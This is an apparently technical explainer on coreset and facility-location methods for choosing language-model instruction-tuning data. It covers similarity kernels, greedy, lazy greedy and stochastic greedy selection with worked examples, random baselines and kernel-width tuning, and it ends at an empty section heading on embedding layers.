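# Coreset and facility-location methods for choosing language-model training data, and the effect of the embedding layer

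## The problem of choosing a small training set

Coreset selection methods pick a small subset of a large dataset so that a model trained on the subset performs about as well as one trained on the whole. One of the main tools is facility location, an objective that comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It scores a subset by how closely the chosen examples resemble the rest of the data. Researchers now apply these methods to language models, neural networks that predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They must first turn each training text into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors often come from a language model, which computes a new set at every layer, so researchers must choose which layer to use.

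Most of this work concerns instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Pretraining on web pages, books and code produces a model that continues text, and instruction tuning turns it into one that answers requests. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of −log p(response | instruction). Each training step therefore adjusts the model to make the response in the data more probable given its instruction.

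The pool is the full set of n available pairs, and the budget, k, is the number of examples a developer may choose from it. Real pools are large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million examples for the instruction-tuning stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. About 302,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, and another 228,000 teach the model to use software tools.

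One of several reasons to train on less data is to save computing time. Instruction tuning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) took four parallel runs, one per candidate learning rate, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumes. This was a small share of the project's total, since pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days. The saving matters more to a group that downloads a finished base model and pays only for the tuning.

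Responses can cost more than computing. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human judgement about which of two responses is better costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs one to two cents. Writing a full answer presumably costs more than judging a pair, and expert answers cost more still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys. If a lawyer wrote four answers an hour, each would cost $100.

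The data pools that developers assemble from many sources also contain near-copies and poor responses. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, built a pool of 5.8 million examples, 4.1 million of them from a single source, Open Orca. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found that scores on three question-answering datasets leveled off by the time they had used half the examples, which suggests that much of the other half was redundant.

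### One example, from text to score

The best subset of size k is the one whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on new data. Trying every subset is infeasible, because even a pool of 100 examples has about 17 trillion subsets of size 10, and each would need its own training run. Every practical method therefore replaces the trained model's loss with something easier to compute. The methods covered here use similarity between vectors.

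Suppose the pool contains the instruction "Why is the sky blue?" with the response "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light." A program splits this text into tokens, perhaps 18 of them, and feeds them to a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of processing blocks called layers, numbered from the input. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new vector for each. In a decoder-only transformer, such as Olmo 3, a token's new vector depends only on that token and the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. With 32 layers, the 18 tokens yield 576 hidden states, each often a few thousand numbers long.

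Selection requires a single vector for each example, called its embedding. Computing it means choosing a layer and a pooling rule, which turns the hidden states of many tokens into one vector. Pandia and colleagues keep the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can depend on the entire text. Ivison and colleagues take a weighted average in which token i of L tokens has weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L), so later tokens, whose hidden states depend on more of the text, count for more. For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

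The next step compares embeddings in pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have similarity 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have similarity 0. The sky example might have similarity 0.9 with a pair about red sunsets and 0.3 with one about French verbs. The full similarity table for a pool of 100,000 examples has ten billion entries, and its size is a practical problem.

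A selection algorithm then uses the similarities to choose k examples. If the sunset pair is already in the subset, the sky pair adds little because the two are similar. Facility location quantifies this by adding up the similarity between each example in the pool and its closest chosen example. The developer trains the model on the chosen pairs, using the loss given above, and tests it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test problems in school mathematics and is scored by the percentage the model gets right.

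The similarity table does not measure what an example would teach the model. The procedure rests on the assumption that samples close together in the vector space tend to share properties, which *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) calls fundamental to machine learning. The vectors determine whether nearby samples share the properties that matter for training. If a layer placed texts near each other because they had the same format, a subset could represent every format in the pool and miss half the skills.

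For this reason, Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, treat the representation and the selection algorithm as separate components, which earlier papers had tended to test together. In their experiments, changing the representation altered the chosen examples more than changing the algorithm did. The choice of embedding layer is part of the representation, but it usually gets little attention. Pandia and colleagues use the last layer, as do Ivison and colleagues.

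### What the subset is for

Selecting training data to be "representative", "diverse" or "relevant" can produce quite different subsets, although papers on data selection often use these words as if they meant the same thing. For example, the subsets could differ when choosing ten items from a pool of 900 arithmetic problems, 90 programming tasks and 10 requests for poems.

If the aim is to represent the pool in its own proportions, the subset would be mostly arithmetic, with nine arithmetic problems, one programming task and no poems. If the aim is to spread out, the subset should include a poem, however rare poems are, because otherwise a whole region of the pool would have no chosen example nearby. The k-centre objective captures only this second aim. It minimises the distance from the worst-represented example to its closest chosen example, so a few outliers can take up places in a small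 subset. Facility location is closer to the first aim because every pool example counts in its sum, but it need not reproduce the pool's proportions. One well-placed choice can represent hundreds of near-identical arithmetic problems and leave room for other kinds of example.

The same difference appears in how papers define "coverage". Moser and colleagues define it as the share of the data that lies within a fixed distance of some chosen example. Pandia and colleagues sort the pool into clusters and measure how much the subset's proportions across the clusters differ from the pool's. A subset can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

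Targeted selection instead aims to choose examples that resemble a given task. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) define targeted selection using a query set, a small sample of examples from the task the model will face. The goal is to find the subset of size k such that a model trained on it has the lowest loss on those queries. One common algorithm cycles through the queries, taking the most similar remaining pool example for each, until it has chosen k examples. If the queries were a few programming questions, all ten examples in the imaginary subset would probably be programming tasks.

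A targeted method has information about the test that a representative method lacks. Ivison and colleagues draw their queries from the same distribution as the test, using as few as eight for GSM8K. Beating random sampling under those conditions is good evidence for targeting, but much weaker evidence that a subset chosen to represent the pool, with no knowledge of the test, would also beat random sampling.

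(Some methods look for difficult examples instead, such as those on which the model's loss is high. These usually score each example on its own and need no comparison between examples, so two near-copies can both rank at the top.)

Methods also differ in when they select examples. In *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from a pool of prompts without responses. They choose k prompts in a single step, using only the pretrained model, and gather responses for those k alone. In active learning, by contrast, developers label a batch, retrain the model, use it to choose the next batch, and repeat. For a large model, the repeated retraining can cost more than the labels it saves.

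Pruning starts with prompts that already have responses. Those responses have been paid for, so the remaining benefits are shorter training or a better model. Pruning can use an embedding that includes the response, while a method that chooses which prompts to have answered has only the prompts. The computing needed for selection also matters more in pruning. A few hours of it are trivial beside the price of 10,000 expert answers at $100 each, but they may cancel much of the saving when only computing is saved. The distinction is somewhat less clear in experiments, because researchers seldom commission new responses for a test. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, selected from 99,000 prompts in an existing dataset and looked up the responses afterwards.

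### Two meanings of "coreset"

In theoretical work a coreset comes with a proof. *A Unified Approach to Coreset Learning* (2021) gives the usual definition: a small weighted subset that provably approximates the loss for every query in a given set. "Query" here has nothing to do with target tasks. It means a candidate solution, for instance one setting θ of a model's parameters. A common form of the guarantee is that, for every allowed θ,

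| total loss on the pool − weighted loss on the subset | ≤ ε × total loss on the pool

where ε is a small number fixed in advance. The weights let one example count for several: a single copy with weight 3 replaces three identical examples with no error at all. Since the bound holds for every θ, a developer can minimise the loss on the subset and know that the result is nearly as good on the whole pool.

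Such subsets exist for simple models, and there are known ways to construct them. Deep networks are harder because a sufficiently flexible network has some parameter setting that fits every chosen example but fails badly on one left out of the subset, and a guarantee for every θ must cover that setting too. *A Unified Approach to Coreset Learning* therefore concludes that the classic worst-case definition seems unachievable for any reasonable neural network. *Provable Data Subset Selection For Efficient Neural Network Training* (2023) instead constructs coresets for a simpler type of network and uses that network to approximate the gradients of a deep one.

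The looser meaning of "coreset" does not require a proof. *Refined Coreset Selection* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a small subset on which training works in practice about as well as on the full data. Whether a subset qualifies must then be tested by experiment for each model and benchmark. Papers on language models nearly always use the word this way. Some also cite a theorem about their selection algorithm, but such a theorem typically bounds how close the algorithm comes to the best value of its similarity objective, not the loss of the trained model.

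### Why the comparison is a random subset

Without a proof, the evidence for a selection method depends on what the experiment compares. Many papers compare the chosen subset with the full pool. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) reports that 5% of a dataset, picked by a quality score, can beat the whole dataset. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), subsets of 10,000 examples beat the uncurated pool in 12 of 18 settings. Taken alone, this comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing well from the effect of training on less data. If the pool is redundant, or if long training on it does harm, 10,000 random examples might beat it too. An experiment can separate the two effects by also comparing the chosen subset with a random subset of the same size, trained with the same settings.

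Random selection is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. A random subset mirrors the pool on average. If a tenth of the pool is programming, a draw of 100 will usually contain between 7 and 13 programming tasks. Drawing a random subset takes almost no computing, whereas embedding the pool requires a model to process every example in it. By the estimates that Ivison and colleagues use, that takes about a third as much computing as one training pass over the same text. A developer who skips embedding could use that computing to train on a larger random subset.

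However, a single random draw is weak evidence of how well random selection works. Chance determines which examples are included, and a draw can easily miss rare kinds. For example, a type of instruction that makes up 1% of the pool is missing from about 37% of draws of 100. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the examples. For these two reasons, Bhatt and colleagues averaged their random baseline over six runs. They used three runs for the other methods, where the subset is fixed and mainly the training varies. On one reasoning benchmark, with the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, the six random runs had a standard error of about half a point. This implies a standard deviation of more than a point for single runs, while the gains the paper reports for its best method are mostly one to two points. Comparing against a single random draw could therefore have hidden a gain of that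 size or shown one that wasn't real.

Papers differ in how they run the random baseline. Nayak and colleagues draw three random subsets and train one model on each. Ivison and colleagues also draw three, but they run most of the competing methods only once, which leaves the training noise in those methods' results unmeasured. They also add a second baseline, a "balanced" random sample that takes equal numbers from each source where possible. This differs from a uniform sample when some sources are much larger than others.

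Two questions remain for experiments to answer. The first is whether the layer that the embeddings come from affects which examples are chosen and how the model trained on them performs. The second is whether subsets chosen to represent the pool outperform random subsets of the same size by more than random subsets differ from one another.

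## The facility-location objective and greedy selection

Facility location adds up each pool example's similarity to its closest chosen example. If V is the pool, S is a subset of it and w(i, j) is the similarity between examples i and j, the score is

f(S) = sum over i in V of [ max over j in S of w(i, j) ]

The empty subset scores zero. The aim is to find the subset of size k with the highest score.

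The objective takes its name from a problem in which a company can open k warehouses and has many possible sites. The value of site j to customer i is w(i, j). Each customer uses the open warehouse that suits them best, so f(S) is the total value to all customers. In data selection, every example in the pool is both a customer (a "client" in Bhatt and colleagues' wording) that needs something similar in the subset and a possible warehouse site. A warehouse can serve any number of customers, and a customer gains nothing from a second warehouse that is no better for them than the first.

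### Diminishing returns

f is practical to optimise because it is monotone and submodular. The gain from adding an example v to a subset S is f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S). Monotone means that this gain is never negative. Submodular means that the gain from adding v never increases as the subset grows, so if A ⊆ B and v is outside B, adding v to A increases f by at least as much as adding v to B.

Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, proves both properties for facility location by looking at one pool example at a time. Let m(i, S) be the similarity between i and its closest member of S. Adding v replaces this with the larger of m(i, S) and w(i, v), so the gain for i is

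max(0, w(i, v) − m(i, S))

The gain is never negative, so f is monotone. If B contains A, then m(i, B) is at least m(i, A), because adding items to a list can't lower its maximum. The gain for i is therefore no larger at B than at A. The same is true of the sum of the gains over all i, so f is submodular.

The proof requires nonnegative similarities, but cosine similarity can be negative. Suppose example i has similarity −0.5 to v and −0.9 to u. Adding v to the empty subset lowers i's term from 0 to −0.5, while adding v to {u} raises it from −0.9 to −0.5, so the gain from adding v is larger for the larger subset. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing negative cosines with zero.

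### Five instructions

Greedy selection starts with an empty subset. At each step, it computes the gain of every remaining example and adds the one with the largest gain, until the subset has k examples.

An example pool contains five instructions: calculate 15% of 80 (A), calculate 20% of 65 (B), explain how to calculate a percentage in a spreadsheet (C), write a poem about autumn (D), and write a short Python program (E). Their assumed similarities are as follows.

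| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

With only one instruction in the subset, the score is the sum of that instruction's row. A has the largest sum, 3.0, so greedy selection takes it first. The gains at each step are:

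| Candidate | Added first | Added after A | Added after A and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | chosen | chosen |
| B | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.9 | chosen |

Greedy selection adds E second, raising the score to 3.9, and D third, raising it to 4.7. The highest possible score is 5.0, for the whole pool.

The gain from adding C shows diminishing returns. After A, adding C would raise C's own term from 0.8 to 1 and E's term from 0.1 to 0.3, for a gain of 0.4. Once E is also in the subset, E's term is already 1, so adding C would gain only 0.2. Ranking the instructions by their separate scores would not account for this. The three highest are A, C and B, but together they score 3.5, the lowest of any three.

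Greedy selection picks the poem and the Python request early because the pool is so small. An isolated example can add at most about 1 to the score, by representing itself. In a large pool, a representative that raises the similarity of each example in a group of 500 by 0.01 adds 5, so greedy selection would take several such representatives before the first outlier.

Yao and colleagues applied the same procedure to 35 language-model benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one item and measuring how much its prompt text overlapped with that of the others. Greedy selection ranked MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, first. Despite being the second-largest benchmark, its successor MMLU-Pro ranked 25th because MMLU already represented it. Two benchmarks from different years of the AIME mathematics competition ranked 8th and 34th.

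### Why the best subset is hard to find

For the five instructions, greedy selection finds the best subset of every size, but it can miss the best subset in other datasets. One such dataset has two arithmetic questions with similarity 0.9 to each other, two programming questions with similarity 0.9 to each other, and an instruction to write a program that does arithmetic, which has similarity 0.6 to all four questions. The arithmetic questions have no similarity to the programming questions. Greedy selection takes the instruction first because it has the highest score alone, 3.4 against 2.5 for any of the questions. The best second choice raises the score to 4.1. One arithmetic question and one programming question would have scored 4.4, but greedy selection never removes an example once it has added it.

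Checking every subset would avoid such mistakes, but a real pool has far too many subsets to score, even though scoring a subset takes much less compute than training a model on it.

Finding the highest-scoring S of size k is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that always finds it is unlikely to exist. For example, take a group of people and let w(i, j) be 1 if i and j know each other or are the same person, and 0 otherwise. Then f(S) counts the people who are in S or know somebody in S. An algorithm that always found the best S could therefore tell whether some k people between them know everyone else. This is the dominating set problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of people, and one that did could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check about as efficiently.

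### What greedy selection guarantees

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedily chosen subset of size k scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that size, provided the function being maximized is monotone, submodular and zero on the empty set.

Alexanderian gives the full proof, which tracks the gap between the greedy score and the best score. Let S* be a best subset of size k, and let S be the greedy subset after some number of steps.

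1. Adding all k members of S* to S would give a score of at least f(S*), because f is monotone. Together, then, they would add at least the gap, f(S*) − f(S).
2. Because f is submodular, the members' separate gains, each measured from S, sum to at least what they add together. At least one member must therefore have a gain of at least the gap divided by k.
3. Greedy selection takes the example with the largest gain in the whole pool, so its next choice closes at least 1/k of the gap.
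4. The gap starts at f(S*), since the empty subset scores zero. After k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of it remains, and this is never more than 1/e.

The guarantee is a little better for small budgets, at 75% for k = 2 and 65% for k = 10. By the same argument, a greedy subset of size 2k scores at least 86% as high as the best subset of size k.

The bound for facility location itself is slightly older. Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser (1977), in *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float*, asked where a company should hold its bank accounts. The company keeps its money until its checks clear, and the clearing time depends on the bank's city and the city where the client cashes the check. The company so wants the few banks that give the longest delays across all its clients, which is facility location with cities in place of training examples. Cornuejols and colleagues proved that the relative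 error of greedy selection on this problem stays below 1/e. They also constructed cases that reach this bound, so it can't be tightened.

For submodular functions in general, improving on greedy selection's guarantee takes far more computing. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that try every set of q starting elements and complete each one greedily. They proved that no algorithm with the same order of computing can guarantee more. With k = 10, trying each element as the starting point raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, but requires running greedy selection 100,000 times in a pool of 100,000 examples.

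In practice, greedy selection usually does much better than the guaranteed 63% of the optimum. Kirchhoff and Bilmes (2014) write in *Submodularity for Data Selection in Statistical Machine Translation* that only very contrived functions produce the worst case. They also note that the guarantee is stronger for functions with low curvature κ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far an example's gain can fall as the subset grows. It is (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, or 91% for κ = 0.2.

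Accounting for curvature improves the guarantee for facility location very little when the pool is redundant. Curvature, κ, is the largest relative drop in any example's gain when it joins last instead of first. In the five-instruction pool, A adds 3.0 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins last, so κ is 0.97 and the guarantee rises only from 63% to 64%. If the pool contains exact duplicates, κ is 1 and the guarantee stays at 63%.

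These guarantees don't cover the accuracy of a model trained on the subset, because the proof uses only the similarity table. Lin and Bilmes (2011), writing about summaries in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, likewise warn that "none of this is useful if the objective function F is inappropriate".

The guarantee also does not imply that greedy selection beats a random subset, even on the objective. The ten possible subsets of three from the five-instruction pool score 4.17 on average, which is 89% of the best score and well above the guaranteed 63%. This percentage depends on the zero point of the similarity scale. Adding 1 to every entry in the table would change none of the greedy choices, but it would add 5 to every score and raise the random average to 95% of the best. A report that a subset reaches 95% of the best objective value therefore means little without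 the value for random subsets.

### Lazy greedy

Plain greedy selection computes n gains at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on. Choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 therefore requires about 950 million gains. Each gain is a sum over the pool. If the program stores m(i, S), the similarity between pool example i and its closest example in the chosen subset S, one gain takes 100,000 comparisons and the whole run takes almost 10^14. Without the stored values, the program would have to search all of S again for each pool example.

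Most of these gains are for examples that have no chance of being the next choice. Michel Minoux published a way to skip many of them in 1978, now known as lazy greedy. It relies on the fact that gains never rise, so a gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on the gain now. The procedure is:

1. Compute every example's gain from the empty subset, add the best example, and keep the other gains in a sorted list.
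2. Take the example at the top of the list and recompute its gain for the current subset.
3. If the new gain is still at least as large as every other number in the list, add the example. Otherwise put it back in the list with its new gain and return to step 2.

In the five-instruction pool, the stored gains after choosing A are C 2.9, B 2.8, E 1.6 and D 1.5. The program recomputes them in that order, and C falls to 0.4, B to 0.1 and E to 0.9. E's new gain is still below the 1.5 stored for D, so the program must recompute D too, which falls to 0.8. E now has the largest gain, and the program adds it. This step saved no computation because the program had to recompute all four gains.

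The next step does save work. D is at the top with a stored gain of 0.8, and recomputing it gives 0.8 again. C's stored gain of 0.4 is out of date (the true value is 0.2), but the true value can't be above 0.4, so the program adds D without recomputing C or B. In total, lazy greedy computes 10 gains here, compared with 12 for plain greedy.

Lazy greedy chooses the same subset as plain greedy, apart from how it breaks ties, so the 63% guarantee still holds. Its running time is harder to predict. *Scaling Submodular Optimization Approaches for Control Applications in Networked Systems* (2018) puts the number of gains it computes between the order of n and the order of nk. Kirchhoff and Bilmes say the number usually grows as n log n in practice, which would be in the low millions for a pool of 100,000 if the constant factor is small.

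### Stochastic greedy

Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014), in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*, reduced the work further by giving up the exact greedy choice. Their algorithm, stochastic greedy, draws a random sample of the remaining examples at each step, computes gains only for the sample, and adds the best example in it. The sample size is

s = (n/k) × ln(1/ε)

where ε is a small number that the user picks. After k steps the algorithm has computed about n × ln(1/ε) gains, whatever the budget. Its subset scores at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible score on average over the random draws.

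A small sample is enough because it only needs to contain one member of the best subset S*, not the single best example. Greedy selection works because each choice closes at least 1/k of the gap, and the members of S* do that on average. With n = 100,000, k = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the sample has 47 examples. At the start, one pool example in ten belongs to S*, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 0.7%. Later, fewer members of S* may be left to find because some are already in the subset, and the proof allows for this.

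The following table compares the three versions for the same pool and budget.

| Method | Gains computed | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | about 950 million | 63% |
| Lazy greedy | between 110,000 and 950 million | 63% |
| Stochastic greedy, ε = 0.01 | about 470,000 | 62% on average |

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues tested stochastic greedy on three kinds of problem. The closest to facility location was choosing representative images from a set of 10,000 small images, with the objective of minimising the average distance from each image to its closest chosen image. Stochastic greedy came close to the score of lazy greedy with far fewer computations. On a larger set of 50,000 images, they could not run lazy greedy. In some experiments, stochastic greedy finished without computing a gain for every item. They trained no models on the chosen images, so these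 results only measure the value of the objective.

Users can also combine lazy greedy with stochastic greedy by keeping old gains as upper bounds within each random sample. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same pool can return different subsets. An experiment that uses stochastic greedy should therefore repeat the selection as well as the training, as it should for a random baseline.

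### From summaries to language-model training

Researchers in speech and language processing began using these methods around 2009. Yao and colleagues trace submodular selection of training data to a 2009 paper by Hui Lin and Jeff Bilmes on choosing which speech recordings to transcribe. In summarization, the pool is the sentences in a collection of documents and the subset is the summary, usually with a word limit.

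Lin and Bilmes listed facility location as one way to measure how well a summary covers its documents, but they proposed a different objective. For each sentence in the documents, it adds up the similarities to all the chosen sentences, not just the closest, and caps the total at a set limit. Two chosen sentences that are each fairly similar to a third can then represent it better than either could alone, which facility location doesn't allow. Lin and Bilmes also added a reward for choosing from many clusters, partly because a pure coverage measure might ignore outliers that belong in a summary.

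Kirchhoff and Bilmes moved from summaries to training data, selecting translated sentences to train a statistical machine translation system, the main kind before neural networks. A common method at the time scored each sentence separately by how typical it was of the target domain and took the highest scores. Kirchhoff and Bilmes noted that this method can't detect redundancy, so one kind of sentence may fill the subset. They considered facility location suitable but didn't use it in their experiments, because comparing all pairs of sentences takes too much computation in a large pool. Instead, they counted features such as short word sequences and gave each feature less credit the more often it had already appeared in the subset. The computation this requires grows with n instead of n².

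*INGENIOUS* (Renduchintala, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2023) brought facility location to language-model pretraining, using it to choose text for BERT and GPT-2, two early models with little more than 100 million parameters each. It computed similarities from the vectors of the model being trained, after an initial period of ordinary training to make those vectors meaningful. It computed the gains with a lazy form of stochastic greedy and split the pool into blocks to keep the similarity table manageable.

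Renduchintala and colleagues used the greedy algorithm to set sampling probabilities, rather than training on the greedy subset itself. They ran the algorithm through every example in a block, recorded each one's gain g when it was added, and gave it a probability proportional to 1 + g + g²/2. Then they drew the training subset at random with those probabilities, and drew a new one at regular intervals. In the five-instruction pool, the first draw would pick A with probability 56% and B, the most redundant instruction, with probability 7%. The model therefore also trains on some redundant text, which they intended as protection against overfitting, but the 63% guarantee doesn't cover a subset drawn this way.

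For instruction tuning, Bhatt and colleagues returned to the plain form of the method and trained on the subset chosen by greedy selection. Their formula is the same as the one for warehouses, but w(i, j) now depends on the model, the layer, the pooling rule and the function that computes similarity between two vectors, whereas in the warehouse problem a customer could report it.

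## Similarity kernels and large pools

Bhatt and colleagues tested the two usual similarity kernels, the rules that turn two embeddings into a similarity. The first is cosine similarity with negative values replaced by zero:

w(i, j) = max(0, cos(x_i, x_j))

Here x_i is the embedding of example i. This kernel has no setting to tune. Yao and colleagues chose it because cosine similarity matches the training objective of embedding models, which are trained to place related texts close together. That reason applies less to the hidden states of an ordinary language model, which is trained to predict tokens.

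The second is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

w(i, j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / γ)

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, and γ is a positive number called the kernel width. Identical embeddings have similarity 1, and a pair whose squared distance equals γ has similarity 1/e, or about 0.37. Similarity falls toward zero as distance grows but is never negative, so this kernel needs no clipping.

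For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(x_i, x_j), so the two kernels rank pairs with positive cosines in the same order. They can still lead to different subsets because facility location sums similarities. Suppose one candidate has cosine 0.7 to each of two unrepresented examples, and another has cosine 0.95 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Clipped cosine gives totals of 1.40 and 1.35, which favours the first candidate. The RBF kernel with γ = 0.2 gives 0.10 and 0.61, which favours the second, because a kernel this narrow gives more weight to one very close match than to two moderate ones.

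### Widths that are too small or too large

The five instructions from the earlier example show both ways the width can fail. If their assumed similarities are cosines between vectors of length 1, the RBF kernel gives these gains as greedy selection adds them one by one:

| Instruction added | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15% of 80) | 1.00 | 2.19 | 4.63 |
| E (Python program) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
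| D (poem) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| C (spreadsheet) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| B (20% of 65) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.02, each instruction has almost no similarity to any other, so the similarity table is close to diagonal, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every candidate has nearly the same gain, so tiny differences or the order of the instructions in the file decide the subset. If the file lists one source after another, the subset could come mostly from the first source. Selection still avoids exact duplicates, because their distance is zero and their similarity is 1.

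At γ = 10, the first instruction already reaches 4.63 of the maximum 5, so later ones can add little, which is called saturation. Greedy selection only compares gains with one another, so small gains matter only if they become so small that rounding errors affect the choice. A large γ has a bigger effect on which examples matter. When γ is much larger than the squared distances, exp(−d²/γ) is approximately 1 − d²/γ, so maximising facility location is nearly the same as minimising the sum of squared distances to the closest chosen example. An outlier at distance 10 then counts as much as 100 examples at distance 1.

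*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) analyses a similar effect for a kernel that decreases linearly with distance. A chosen example represents itself at distance zero, so adding an outlier always raises the facility-location score by at least the outlier's distance to the closest chosen example. Facility location therefore tends to select the noisiest examples. The vectors are gradients, which describe how each example in a training batch would change the model, rather than embeddings of a whole pool.

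The paper addresses this by setting the diagonal of the table to zero, so that no example can represent itself. The objective remains monotone and submodular, so greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee. In the paper's test, this version did better than ordinary facility location but worse than the paper's own method. A drawback is that, in the original table for the five instructions, greedy selection would now choose the spreadsheet question second instead of the Python request, because only another example can represent A.

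### Choosing the width

Bhatt and colleagues choose the kernel width γ before anyone writes a response. They run greedy selection up to the full budget for several widths, plot the gain at each step, and reject widths whose gains drop off too early. This requires one selection run per width and no training.

Bhatt and colleagues tried six kernel widths (γ), from 0.001 to 10, when choosing 45,000 examples from a pool of 99,000. The gain from each added example became very small within the first 1,000 choices at γ = 10 and within the first 10,000 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.1, it was still falling after 20,000 choices. The gain stayed fairly stable through all 45,000 choices at γ = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, so they treated that range as safe.

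The curve is more useful for ruling out large widths than small ones. A diagonal table gives the flattest possible curve because every gain is 1, but the choice is then arbitrary, as in the γ = 0.02 column above. A user therefore needs a separate reason to reject very small widths. Bhatt and colleagues give 0.0001 as an example of a width that makes the table nearly diagonal.

They then trained the 2023 model Llama 2 7B on subsets chosen with four widths from the lower part of the range. They tested it on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the mean of three training runs and its standard error, for 45,000 examples.

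| Width γ | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47.04 ± 0.69 | 40.56 ± 0.86 |
| 0.002 | 47.63 ± 0.24 | 41.30 ± 0.60 |
| 0.003 | 47.96 ± 0.25 | 41.99 ± 0.73 |
| 0.004 | 47.94 ± 0.49 | 41.35 ± 1.04 |

Both scores peak at a width of 0.003, and all four widths beat the average for random subsets. The differences between widths are too small to identify the best one. On each benchmark, the gap between 0.001 and 0.003 is about 1.3 times its standard error. The sweep suggests that width matters little within this fourfold range. It doesn't test whether the widths that the gain curve rules out would have produced worse models.

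The results for clipped cosine give some indirect evidence on that question, since Bhatt and colleagues suspect that this kernel saturates. Selecting 30,000 examples with it gave scores of 45.9 on MMLU and 39.8 on BBH, compared with 47.1 and 41.1 for the RBF kernel with γ = 0.002. With 45,000 examples, the gaps narrowed to 0.6 and 0.8 points. Saturation may explain the difference, but the two kernels also treat the lengths of the embeddings differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation.

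The best width also depends on the budget, because a width that works for one budget may be too small for a much tighter one. If 45,000 chosen examples represent a pool of 99,000, each represents about two examples, including itself, and a narrow kernel is enough. If only 1,000 examples represent the same pool, each represents 99, and the narrow kernel might give most of those 99 a similarity near zero.

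Yao and colleagues use the ratio n/k directly. They found that the full table of clipped cosines saturates quickly, because one well-placed example has a nonzero similarity to most of the pool. After the first few choices, the gains fell by several orders of magnitude. Their solution, published in July 2026, keeps only the t largest entries in each row and sets the rest to zero, where

t = αn/k, rounded up

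With α = 1, each example keeps about N/k neighbours, where N is the pool size and k is the number of examples chosen. This is the average number of examples that each chosen one represents. For 200 prompts chosen from a pool of 61,498, each row keeps 308 entries, or 0.5% of the table.

Like γ, α can be too small or too large. If it is too small, the groups that different candidates represent rarely overlap, and nearly all candidates have the same gain. If it is too large, the table is almost full again and the gains fall sharply within the first few dozen choices. Yao and colleagues tuned α using the benchmark scores of some models and tested the chosen value on others.

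However, they were selecting benchmark prompts, not training data. They wanted a few prompts on which a model's scores would predict its scores on all 35 benchmarks. Their results show that sparsifying the table can prevent saturation, but they did not train any model on the chosen prompts.

### What a change of layer does to the kernel

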